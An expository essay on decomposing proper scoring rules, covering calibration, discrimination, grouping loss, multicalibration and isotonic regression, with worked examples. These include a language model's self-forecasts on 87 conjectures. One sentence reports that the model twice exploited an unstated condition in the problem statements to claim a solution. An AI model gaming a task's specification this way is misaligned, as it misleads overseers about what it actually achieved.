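The discrimination term is meant to measure how much information a forecaster has. DeGroot and Fienberg compared forecasters' information without a scoring rule, using a method from David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. Forecaster A is sufficient for forecaster B if someone who sees only A's reports could use a random device to produce reports with the same statistical relationship to the outcomes as B's.

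Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters, A and B, are both calibrated. A says 0.2 on half the days and 0.8 on the others, while B says 0.35 or 0.65. We can imitate B by randomizing A's forecasts. When A says 0.8, we announce 0.65 with probability 0.75 and 0.35 otherwise. When A says 0.2, we announce 0.65 with probability 0.25 and 0.35 otherwise. On the days when we announce 0.65, it rains 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time, just as it does when B says 0.65. We can't recover A's forecasts by randomizing B's, because randomizing can't make forecasts more informative.

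Bröcker proved that if A is sufficient for B, A's discrimination term is at least as large as B's under every strictly proper rule. The difference between the two terms is the expected divergence between the outcome frequencies given A's report and those given B's. In the example, the Brier discrimination terms are 0.09 for A and 0.0225 for B. Among calibrated forecasters, one who is always right is sufficient for all the others, and all the others are sufficient for one who always reports the base rate.

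Bröcker uses this decomposition to make an epistemological case for proper scores. Scoring rules began as a way of paying people to reveal their beliefs, but he argues that proper scores also measure something worth having in a weather model or a spam filter, which can't be paid. Calibration and sufficiency are desirable apart from any score, because users want to take probabilities at face value and prefer a forecaster whose reports could replace another's. Every strictly proper rule penalizes any departure from calibration and never gives the better-informed forecaster a smaller discrimination term.

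He notes that if the forecasters are not calibrated, sufficiency doesn't determine which gets the better score. The earlier classifier that reports 0.02 for every positive and 0.01 for every negative is sufficient for any forecaster, but at a base rate of 0.7 its Brier score is 0.672, worse than the 0.21 of a forecaster who always says 0.7.

Sufficiency also leaves many pairs of forecasters unranked. Suppose again that it rains on half of all days. One calibrated forecaster is certain and right on a fifth of the days and says 0.5 on the rest. Another calibrated forecaster always says 0.25 or 0.75. The Brier score gives the second more discrimination (0.0625 against 0.05), while the log score gives the first more (0.139 against 0.131). All proper rules would agree if one forecaster were sufficient for the other, so neither is. Sufficiency will usually also fail to rank two classifiers that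 use different features, so Bröcker's argument justifies using some strictly proper rule but seldom helps with choosing one. It does give a ranking when one classifier's reports are a function of the other's. For example, rounding probabilities to the nearest tenth can never raise the discrimination term.

### A language model's forecasts for 87 conjectures

The terms are easy to work out by hand for the forecasts in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). On August 12, 2026, the researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved spaces with differential equations. Half had to be obscure and half moderately well known, and all had to be conjectures the model estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model gave a probability of success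 for each one before attempting it, then worked on them until September 1 with access to the literature and to computation. The researchers counted a conjecture as solved only if the model produced a proof or counterexample in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and they had checked that the Lean statement matched the original.

The researchers excluded 13 conjectures. Eight had been solved before the forecasts, three were not clear true-or-false questions, and in two cases the model had exploited the researchers' failure to state a condition. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, or 10.3%. Its average forecast was 61.7%.

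Khaitan and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.351 and an AUC of 0.714, but no decomposition. Their five forecast bands are enough to calculate one. The last two columns give each band's contribution, which is its share of the 87 conjectures times the squared difference in question:

| Forecast band | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
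| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.1100 | 0.0015 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.0706 | 0.0006 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.0586 | 0.0010 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.0186 | 0.0068 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0.0093 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 87 | 0.617 | 9 | 0.103 | 0.267 | 0.010 |

The first band contributes 42/87 × (0.525 − 0.048)² = 0.110 to miscalibration and 42/87 × (0.048 − 0.103)² = 0.0015 to discrimination. Over all the bands, miscalibration totals 0.267 and discrimination totals 0.010. Uncertainty is 0.103 × 0.897 = 0.093, so the Brier score is 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350.

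The published figure is 0.351 because the forecasts within a band were not all equal. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the three terms add up exactly only if each group contains a single forecast value. Otherwise, one has to add the variance of the forecasts within bands and subtract twice their covariance with the outcomes. The variance adds 0.0006. The covariance is slightly negative, since the solved conjectures within bands tended to have the lower forecasts, so subtracting it adds another 0.0004. Rounding of the published means accounts for the rest. Khaitan and colleagues also list the individual forecasts, which take only ten distinct values among the 87 conjectures. Grouping by those values gives 0.271 − 0.012 + 0.093, which matches 0.351 to within rounding.

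Almost all of the model's loss is miscalibration. Always forecasting 10.3% would have scored 0.093, and even always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25. Replacing each band's forecasts with the share solved in that band would have scored 0.083, but that figure is optimistic because it uses the same nine successes to set and test the probabilities.

The rain forecasts from 1920 in the first section make a useful contrast. With every forecast at the middle of its bin, their terms are:

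| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecasts, 1920 | 0.003 | 0.055 | 0.244 | 0.193 |
| Language model, 87 conjectures | 0.267 | 0.010 | 0.093 | 0.350 |

Recalibration would barely have improved the rain forecaster's score, which seems to be normal in meteorology. According to Yates, Sanders concluded from years of research that miscalibration typically contributed much less to the Brier score than refinement did, and that forecasts four days ahead were worse than forecasts one day ahead largely because they discriminated less. Yates complained that psychologists nevertheless studied calibration almost exclusively. His complaint would be misplaced for the language model, whose problem is almost entirely miscalibration.

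The model's discrimination term needs more caution than its miscalibration term. About two thirds of it comes from the eight conjectures with forecasts in the 0.80s, and with one success fewer there it would fall from 0.010 to 0.005. Distributing the nine successes over the 87 conjectures at random would produce about 0.004 on average, since binned estimates of this term are biased upwards. The successes were not independent either. Five of the nine belong to two groups of closely related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled whole groups of related problems, the 95% interval for the AUC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 of pure chance. (This was for the 92 conjectures still open at the time of the forecasts, before the last five exclusions.)

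The model also picked the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so the results don't cover lower ratings. The paper doesn't report how much effort went into each conjecture. If the model worked harder on those it had rated highly, some of the apparent discrimination would come from the extra effort.

The forecasts were still poorly calibrated. They averaged 62% against a success rate of 10%, a gap far too large for nine or ten unlucky problems to explain. Their ranking may be useful, however. The 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 0.75 contained four of the nine successes, a rate of 24%, compared with 7% for the others.

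### Yates's covariance decomposition

Yates proposed a different split of the Brier score that needs no bins:

E(Q − Y)² = Var(Y) + Var(Q) + (E Q − π)² − 2 Cov(Q, Y)

The first term is the same uncertainty term as before. The third, calibration-in-the-large, is the squared gap between the average report and the base rate. The covariance, which Yates considered central to forecasting skill, is large when the classifier gives higher probabilities to positives than to negatives. It equals π(1 − π) times the difference between the average reports for positives and negatives.

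For the 87 conjectures, the terms are 0.0927 + 0.0118 + 0.2636 − 0.0172 = 0.351. Nearly all of the miscalibration of 0.267 comes from the forecasts being too high on average. Lowering every forecast by 0.51 would have reduced the score to about 0.087, which is better than always forecasting the base rate. The average forecast was 0.70 for the conjectures that the model solved and 0.61 for those it didn't.

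The covariance also shows whether forecasts tend to move with or against outcomes, which Murphy's discrimination term hides by squaring the differences. In Yates's experiment, 38 people forecast whether the home team would win each of 20 college basketball games. Only nine did better than the base rate, and 15 did worse than if they had said 0.5 every time. The worst forecaster had a negative covariance, having given the home team lower chances on average in the games it won than in the games it lost. Murphy's term would still show some discrimination for this forecaster. That is defensible, because reliably wrong forecasts carry information and recalibration could make them useful. But the sign matters to someone who has to use the forecasts without recalibrating them.

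Yates divides the variance of the reports into the minimum needed to produce the observed covariance and an "excess", which he interprets as responsiveness to things unrelated to the event. This is a weakness of his scheme, because the minimum is reached only when all positives get one report and all negatives another, which even a perfectly calibrated forecaster rarely achieves. The forecaster above who says 0.2 or 0.8 has a variance of 0.09, of which 0.058 would count as excess, although the reports are calibrated and shrinking them would worsen the score. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, add that the excess depends on the covariance and is therefore hard to compare between forecasters.

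### How far the terms can be interpreted

The decomposition helps make scores interpretable when one compares classifiers on the same cases with the same scoring rule. Its terms can mislead when the comparison is between different populations or different rules.

Total scores are not comparable across populations. Webster, in *Decomposing the Brier score as simple expectations*, compares forecasts that a fair coin will land heads once with forecasts that it will land heads twice in a row. Both forecasters can be perfectly calibrated and use all the available information, but their expected scores are 0.25 and about 0.19. Yates imagines two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. In his example, 10% of the first one's patients and 45% of the second one's had the disease, so always reporting the base rate would have scored 0.09 and 0.2475. The first diagnostician did worse than the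 base rate and the second did better, even though the first had the better Brier score.

Yates concluded that one should leave out the uncertainty term and compare the rest. This helps, but the discrimination term depends on the base rate as well. Consider a test that flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, and suppose that someone has recalibrated it perfectly for each population:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% |
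|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination, Brier score | 0.090 | 0.0002 |
| As a share of uncertainty | 36% | 2% |
| Discrimination, log score | 0.193 | 0.008 |
| As a share of uncertainty | 28% | 15% |

The test separates positives from negatives equally well in both populations, with the same AUC, but the Brier discrimination term is about 400 times smaller in the rare-disease population. Dividing by the uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, and the fraction of uncertainty the test removes in that population still differs by a factor of about seven between the Brier and log scores. The log score gives more weight to decisions with low thresholds, where a change in risk from 1% to 4% can matter a lot.

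The discrimination term therefore differs from the AUC. It measures how much the outcome frequencies differ between reports, in the units of a particular scoring rule and for a particular population. Yates gives the absurd example of a stock analyst who reports even tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4, etc.) on days when the market rises and odd tenths on all other days. Each report goes with only one outcome, so the discrimination term is at its maximum. But the AUC is 0.5 if the analyst uses all the even tenths equally often and all the odd tenths equally often.

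The opposite can happen with a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. For the 87 conjectures, the AUC is 0.714, but the discrimination term for accuracy is exactly zero. Fewer than half of the conjectures in each band were solved, so someone using the recalibrated forecasts would predict "won't solve" every time, as they would from the base rate alone. The forecasts could still help someone choose which conjectures to try first, but accuracy doesn't measure how useful they are for that.

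Even the choice of which outcome to call positive can change the three terms. In a forecasting tournament with questions about elections, wars and share prices, "yes" has no common meaning, and according to Merkle and Hartman neither does the base rate of "yes". Suppose a forecaster gives 0.8 to each of ten events and eight happen. If "yes" always means that the event happens, the uncertainty is 0.16 and the other two terms are zero. Suppose five of the questions, including one of the two about events that didn't happen, are then reworded so that "yes" means that the event doesn't happen. The forecaster now reports 0.8 five times and 0.2 five times, the uncertainty is 0.25 and the discrimination is 0.09. The Brier score is still 0.16, and the forecaster's knowledge hasn't changed. Merkle and Hartman therefore average the terms over many ways of assigning the labels. The problem doesn't arise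 for a single classifier with one fixed positive class, such as spam.

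## What a calibrated score can still hide

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives each patient in a group a 60% chance of cancer. Half of the group might have cancer for certain while the other half has only a 20% chance. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses a case like this to correct the common misreading that a calibrated classifier reports each case's true probability. The loss from differences in true probability within such a group is called grouping loss.

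### From the score to the features

As before, Q is the report and C is the share of positives among cases with the same report. Let T be the share of positives among cases with the same features, meaning the same value for every input available to the classifier. T is the best probability anyone could give using those inputs, and usually nobody knows it.

C is the average of T over the cases that share a report, so T varies around C and

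E[T²] = E[C²] + E(T − C)²

Refinement, the loss left after perfect recalibration, is E[C(1 − C)], or π − E[C²]. Substituting for E[C²] splits it into E(T − C)² and E[T(1 − T)], and the whole Brier score becomes

E(Q − Y)² = E(Q − C)² + E(T − C)² + E[T(1 − T)]

The first term is miscalibration, the second is grouping loss, and the third is the loss that remains even with perfect use of all the features. For any proper rule, the three terms are E d(Q, C), E d(C, T) and E H(T).

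Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common types of case, whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. A classifier reports 0.5 for everyone. Half of all cases are positive, so it is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.25 splits as follows:

- Miscalibration is (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0.
- Grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16, because both types are 0.4 away from the report.
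- The remaining loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both types.

Under the log score, the same classifier's loss of 0.693 splits into 0, 0.368 and 0.325. The 0.368 is the information the features still carry about the label once the score is known.

Grouping loss is also the gap between the score's discrimination and the most discrimination the features allow. Discrimination is the variance of C, and grouping loss is the average variance of T around C. They add up to the variance of T, which is that maximum. In the example, the maximum is 0.16 and the constant score has zero discrimination, so its grouping loss is 0.16.

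Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive the split from a chain rule for nested levels of information. At each level, the calibrated probability is the share of positives among cases that look the same. Moving to a finer level reduces the remaining loss by the average divergence between the two levels' probabilities. Calibration therefore depends on the level of information. The report of 0.5 is calibrated for someone who knows only the score, but not for someone who also knows the type.

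The hidden differences can be extreme. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, imagine a language model that is 80% confident in every answer. It is right 80% of the time, and all its mistakes are on questions where it confuses minutes with hours. Its expected calibration error is zero, although anyone who looked at the questions could predict every mistake. Its Brier score is 0.16, all of which is grouping loss.

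### Kull and Flach's four terms

Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, also divide the miscalibration term. The first part, which they call adjustment loss, arises when the average report differs from the base rate. For the Brier score, this loss equals the squared gap (E Q − π)² from Yates's decomposition, and adding the right constant to every report removes it. For the log score with two classes, multiplying the odds of every report by the right constant factor removes it. Both corrections require only the reports and the base rate, not labels for individual cases.

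Their example has eight cases, five of them positive. The features of two cases guarantee a positive label, and the other six have a true probability of 0.5. A model reports 0.9 for the two certain cases and two of the others, and 0.3 for the remaining four. Its average report is 0.6, while the base rate is 0.625. (Kull and Flach's own Brier figures are twice as large because they add up both classes. The log figures are rounded.)

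| Term | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment loss | 0.0006 | 0.002 |
| Rest of miscalibration | 0.0306 | 0.088 |
| Grouping loss | 0.0313 | 0.108 |
| Remaining loss | 0.1875 | 0.520 |
| Total | 0.2500 | 0.717 |

Adding 0.025 to every report removes the adjustment loss under the Brier score, but it worsens the log score from 0.717 to 0.732. Kull and Flach prove that the Brier and log scores each have their own correction, which always helps if the average report didn't match the base rate and the base rate is known exactly. Other proper rules may have no such correction, so the four-term split is less general than the three-term one.

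Here adjustment loss is tiny, but it made up nearly all of the miscalibration in the language model's forecasts for the 87 conjectures.

### Why recalibration can't remove grouping loss

Recalibration gives cases with the same score the same new score. If it also keeps different scores different, the groups don't change, and neither does the grouping loss. For example, Kull and Flach's second model outputs 0.4 where the first outputs 0.3. This improves the Brier score to 0.235, but the second model groups the same cases together, so its grouping loss is the same.

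If recalibration gives two different scores the same value, their groups merge and grouping loss rises by the variance of C within the merged group. In the eight-case example, C is 0.75 for the first four cases and 0.5 for the others. Reporting 0.625 for all eight would be perfectly calibrated but would raise the grouping loss from 0.031 to 0.047.

Rounding and binning merge scores, and so do recalibration methods that are not allowed to reverse the order of the scores. Suppose cases scored 0.3 are positive 60% of the time and equally common cases scored 0.7 are positive 40% of the time. The best order-preserving correction gives both groups a score of 0.5, which adds 0.01 to the grouping loss. Dey and colleagues call this increase the pooling gap and note that checking the new score's calibration cannot reveal it.

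How much grouping loss harms decisions depends on the threshold. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that no decision rule based on the score alone beats recalibrating it and applying the usual threshold. Grouping loss can still make that rule worse than one based on all the features. Take the two types with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and suppose that a false alarm and a miss each carry a loss of 0.5. Someone who sees only the score of 0.5 loses 0.25 per case on average, whether they act or not, while someone who knows the types loses 0.05. If the threshold is 0.95 instead, neither of them would ever act, so the same grouping loss has no effect on their decisions.

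### Measuring it

Grouping loss is difficult to measure because T is unknown. In 2022, Perez-Lebel and colleagues showed how to estimate a lower bound. They grouped test cases with similar scores and used a decision tree to split each group by features into regions with different shares of positives. They then measured those shares on separate data, so that chance patterns fitted by the tree would not inflate the estimate. If cases scored 0.7 fall into two equal regions where 60% and 80% are positive, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.1² = 0.01. It could be higher, since T may also vary within a region.

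Two corrections keep the estimate from being too high. One accounts for the shares in small regions differing partly by chance. The other accounts for the slightly different scores within a bin, because the exact scores already capture some of the variation in T there.

They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On 30,000 unusual test pictures, such as paintings, tattoos and origami, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, which recalibration did not remove. After recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarly, BART, a language model they used to sort questions by topic, had grouping loss on five new topics but none that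 they detected on the five it was trained on. A lower bound near zero is only weak evidence that the loss is absent, but the contrast suggests that calibration is a poorer guide to individual cases when the data are unfamiliar.

*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) was the first study of grouping loss in models that generate text. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026) developed estimators that approach the true grouping loss as data accumulate, instead of only bounding it. They found substantial grouping loss when language models answered questions, but less in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

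Dey and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by using the score alone. For four language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, they trained a predictor that could use the model's internal states to estimate whether an answer was right. They compared it with the order-preserving function of the model's score that best fit the predictor's output. On 3,270 yes/no questions, the predictor's Brier score was better by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models. On a set of science questions, the advantage was clear for only one model.

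One can compare two classifiers without estimating T. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) estimate refinement by the loss that remains after a good recalibration. This loss is the sum of the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, and the irreducible loss is the same for every classifier that has the same features and cases. If one classifier scores 0.20 after recalibration and another scores 0.18, the first has about 0.02 more grouping loss, even though the total grouping loss of each is unknown.

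### One case, many groups

A patient who hears "60%" wants to know about her own case, and it is unclear whether there is a single correct number for it. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two calibrated forecasters each say 0.8 or 0.2, based on separate evidence that is independent given the outcome. In one case, the first says 0.8 and the second says 0.2. Neither has made a mistake. Someone who knows both reports should say 0.5, and if both forecasters had said 0.8, that person should say about 0.94. (Averaging the two reports would give 0.8, an example of Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's point that combining calibrated forecasts does not generally give a calibrated one.)

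Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which John Venn described in 1866. Everyone belongs to many groups, defined by traits such as age, occupation and family history, and a disease has a different frequency in each. If probabilities are frequencies, the problem is which group's frequency to use as this person's probability.

Hans Reichenbach's answer was to use the narrowest group with reliable statistics. The chain rule supports choosing a narrow group, since the true frequencies of narrower groups never have a worse expected score. Reliable statistics matter because those frequencies have to be estimated. Suppose a group with a rate of 30% consists of two equal halves with rates of 25% and 35%. Predicting the true rate of each half instead of 30% improves the expected Brier score by 0.0025, but each half has fewer cases from which to estimate its rate. With estimated rates,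 separating the halves improves the expected score only if each half has more than about 40 past cases.

Reichenbach's rule often gives no answer when groups overlap. If 30% of people with a certain gene and 10% of regular swimmers get a disease, these figures do not determine the rate among swimmers with the gene. If few people belong to both groups, that rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. With enough features, every patient is the only member of her narrowest group.

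Others reject starting from groups. On the propensity view, each patient has her own chance of disease, fixed by her physical circumstances, and group frequencies are only evidence about it. But nobody can observe this chance, since each patient either gets the disease or doesn't. For subjectivists such as Bruno de Finetti, a probability is someone's degree of belief, so people can have different probabilities for the same patient without any of them being wrong.

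The statistician Philip Dawid calls views that start from groups "groupist" and those that start from single cases "individualist", and he finds problems with both. In the 1980s he proved a result that connects them. If two forecasters predict an endless sequence of cases from the same information, and both are calibrated on every subsequence that a computable rule could select in advance, their probabilities must agree in the long run. In principle, then, frequencies can determine probabilities for individual cases, relative to a given body of information. But this takes infinitely many tests on infinite data, and the proof doesn't show how to find such a forecaster. Dawid still considers individual risk an elusive concept.

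For a classifier, the most useful position is that "the probability for this case" has a definite value only once we specify the information used and the population. More information gives a better value on average, but it does not make the earlier value wrong.

### Calibration within many groups at once

One can test calibration within any division of the cases. Yang, Zhan and Gan, in *Beyond Probability Partitions*, define a calibration error that allows for this, with the usual division by score as a special case. Multicalibration goes further by using many groups that may overlap. For every group g in a chosen collection and every report s, it requires approximately

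P(Y = 1 | Q = s, case in g) = s

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 for all groups that a given class of efficient computations can identify. The usual method looks for cases in one group that received the same report but whose observed share of positives differs noticeably from it. It then changes their report to that share and searches again. A correction that affects a share m of all cases and closes a gap of size a lowers the Brier score by m × a². The score can't fall below zero, so if each correction affects at least 1% of cases and closes a gap of at least 0.05, a classifier that starts with a Brier score of 0.25 needs at most 10,000 corrections.

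Unlike recalibration, multicalibration uses the features, so it can reduce grouping loss. If the collection of groups includes the two types from the earlier example, a report of 0.5 for everyone would be miscalibrated within each type, and multicalibration would move the reports to 0.9 and 0.1. In experiments on language tasks, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues found that multicalibration led to better decisions than recalibration alone and took fewer resources than fine-tuning the model.

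The guarantee covers only the chosen groups. Suppose two yes/no features, A and B, divide the population into four equally common types. The true probability is 0.9 for cases with both features or neither, and 0.1 for cases with exactly one. Reporting 0.5 for everyone is calibrated among cases with A, without A, with B and without B, but it differs from the true probability by 0.4 in every case. Adding the group with both features to the collection would reveal the error.

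More groups require more data, because each combination of group and report needs enough cases for a reliable estimate. Rare cases are the hardest to cover, and *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) argues that predictions in sparse regions of the feature space are systematically miscalibrated. The usual method also has to round the reports to a limited number of values. According to *Discretization-Free Multicalibration Through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, this introduces rounding error, adds a setting that strongly affects the results, and may distort the reports in ways that make them less useful for decisions. The paper proposes a method that avoids rounding.

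Multicalibration solves part of the reference class problem. A patient who belongs to several of the chosen groups receives one number, and in each of those groups it matches the frequency of the outcome among patients who received the same number. She no longer has to choose between those groups, but someone still has to choose which groups to include, and different classifiers can be multicalibrated on the same groups. In the example with A and B, a classifier that reports the true values of 0.9 and 0.1 passes the same four tests as the one that always reports 0.5. Dawid's theorem avoids this ambiguity only by requiring calibration on every computable selection.

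### Is the remaining loss irreducible?

Many authors call the first two terms of the chain epistemic, because a better model could remove them, and the third irreducible, or aleatoric. The third term is defined relative to the features, so changing the features changes its size. Kull and Flach attribute this loss to inherent uncertainty in the classification task, which makes it sound like a fact about the world alone.

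The eight cases have two features each, and the first model uses only one of them. If we delete the unused feature, the first four cases become indistinguishable and each has a probability of 0.75. The reports, the labels and the Brier score of 0.25 stay the same, but the grouping loss falls from 0.031 to zero and the irreducible loss rises from 0.188 to 0.219, because the loss previously attributed to the model now counts as irreducible.

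Adding features can move the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty the other way. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) builds on this idea. Its main hypothesis is that adding new kinds of data about each case reduces aleatoric uncertainty, while collecting more cases reduces epistemic uncertainty.

Some loss might remain even if every possible feature were added. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado extend their chain with one more level, the objective chance of the outcome given the full state of the world. This splits the remaining loss into a part due to differences in chance among cases with the same features, and a part that would remain even if one knew the chances. For example, the cases with a true probability of 0.9 have a remaining loss of 0.09. Perhaps each of them has a chance of exactly 0.9, in which case no new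 measurement could reduce the loss. Or perhaps nine in ten were certain to be positive and the rest certain to be negative, for reasons that nobody recorded, in which case the right measurement would eliminate it. Both possibilities produce the same data, so we cannot tell from the existing features and labels which is true.

The third term is still objective in one sense, because no classifier restricted to the same features can have a lower expected loss on that population. If a hospital's risk model has reached the irreducible loss, a better algorithm won't help with the measurements the hospital already has, but a new blood test might.

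## Estimating calibration from data and repairing it

Measuring miscalibration and removing it are the same statistical problem. Both depend on the function

C(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s)

which gives the share of positives among cases with the score s. Someone who knew this function could work out the miscalibration term from the gaps between s and C(s), and could remove it by reporting C(s) instead of s. Berta and colleagues, who estimate refinement by the loss that remains after a good recalibration, accordingly estimate miscalibration by the drop in loss.

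Scores rarely repeat, so every method of estimating C at a given score has to use cases with other scores. The methods differ in what they assume about C to do this.

### What binning does to the estimates

Binning treats C as constant within each bin, so the result depends on where the bins begin and end. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots the same 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width, and the three reliability diagrams look drastically different. Bins with equal numbers of cases often give unstable diagrams too, because many forecasts can share a value on the border between two bins.

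Binned estimates are also biased. Wide bins hide miscalibration, as happened when the 1920 rain table shrank to two bins. Narrow bins exaggerate it, because the share of positives in a small bin differs from its true value by chance, and the terms of the decomposition include this error as if it were a real difference.

We can calculate the size of the second effect. Suppose the scores carry no information, so every case is positive with probability π, independently of the others. In a bin with n_b cases, the observed share varies around π with variance π(1 − π)/n_b. The estimated discrimination term weights each bin by n_b/N, so the bin sizes cancel and every bin adds π(1 − π)/N on average. With K bins, that makes K such contributions. One of them drops out because the term measures distances from the observed base rate, which varies with the same data. The estimated discrimination therefore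 averages

(K − 1)/N × π(1 − π)

although the true value is zero.

For the language model's forecasts on 87 conjectures, grouped into five bands, this is 4/87 × 0.093 = 0.004, the chance contribution mentioned earlier. Grouping by the ten distinct forecast values instead raised the estimate from 0.010 to 0.012, but it raised the chance contribution by more, to 9/87 × 0.093 = 0.010.

The miscalibration term has a similar bias. Even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster reports q_b in bin b, the measured miscalibration is on average the sum of q_b(1 − q_b) over the bins, divided by N. For the 1920 rain forecasts, with each forecast at the middle of its bin, this comes to 0.013. The measured value was 0.003, so the table gives no evidence that the forecaster was miscalibrated.

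More data reduce the noise, but not the error from bins that are too wide. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that estimates from a fixed number of bins generally don't converge to the truth. With m equally filled bins and n cases, the variance grows like m/n, while the squared error from averaging within bins falls like 1/m². The best balance is for m to grow with the cube root of n, so the number of bins should only double when the number of cases grows eightfold.

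### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data. It assumes only that C never falls as the score rises, which is reasonable if higher scores are meant to indicate more likely positives. Among all such functions, it picks the one with the smallest squared distance from the labels. A simple procedure called pool-adjacent-violators finds this function.

For example, eight cases in order of score might have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The procedure first uses each label as the estimate for its case, then moves up the list and merges neighbours wherever the estimate would fall.

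- The case at 0.2 has the estimate 1 and the case at 0.3 has 0. We pool them, and both get 1/2.
- The case at 0.4 has 0, which is below 1/2. It joins the group, and all three get 1/3.
- The case at 0.6 has 1, which is above 1/3, so it stays as it is for now.
- The case at 0.7 has 0, so we pool it with the case at 0.6, and both get 1/2. This is still above 1/3, so the pooling stops there.
- The last two cases both have 1 and need no change.

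| Score | Label | After the first pooling | After the second | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each final estimate is the share of positives in its group. No other non-decreasing function has a better average score on these cases under squared error or any other proper scoring rule.

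Dimitriadis and colleagues use this fit in a decomposition they call CORP (consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on pool-adjacent-violators), which needs only three average scores. In the example, the Brier score is 0.200 for the original scores, 0.146 for the isotonic estimates, and 0.250 for always reporting the base rate of 1/2. Miscalibration is the first minus the second, or 0.054, and discrimination is the third minus the second, or 0.104. Neither can be negative, and the terms add up exactly, 0.054 − 0.104 + 0.250 = 0.200, without the extra within-bin terms that binning requires.

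The assumption about the order matters a lot here. If each score had its own bin, the "recalibrated" probabilities would be the labels themselves, with a Brier score of zero. Discrimination would be 0.250, its maximum, and would reach its maximum for any other set of labels too.

For the rain in Niamey, where the uncertainty term is 0.244, CORP gives the following results:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score after recalibration |
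|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of weather simulations | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| The same ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.189 |

The ensemble, from a leading European forecasting centre, did worse than always reporting the base rate, but almost all of its disadvantage came from miscalibration, and its discrimination was the second best. The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration and apparently some of the discrimination, though with only 92 days of data a difference of 0.014 could easily be due to chance.

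CORP is still biased in small samples. Its miscalibration term can't be negative, so its average must be above zero even for a calibrated classifier. The diagrams therefore include bands that show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve would typically stray from the diagonal. In simulations, CORP estimated C more accurately than binning at every sample size, except where the true curve was nearly flat and binning with a few bins did slightly better.

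Isotonic regression has another weakness at the ends of the scale. In the example, the top two cases are positive, so the fit assigns a probability of 1 to every future case with a score of 0.8 or more. One negative among those cases would make the log score infinite. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, point out that using the raw share of positives is equivalent to a Bayesian estimate with the Haldane prior, which puts all its weight on probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. An estimate that appears to involve no prior can therefore match one from a very strong prior, under which a single positive case is enough for complete certainty. A flat prior instead gives (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k positives in n cases, which is 2/3 after one positive out of one and 3/4 after two out of two.

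### Which calibration measures are worth estimating

People should be able to estimate a measure of calibration from data, and a low value should mean that they can safely act on the probabilities. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) call these properties testability and actionability, and show that two well-known measures each lack one.

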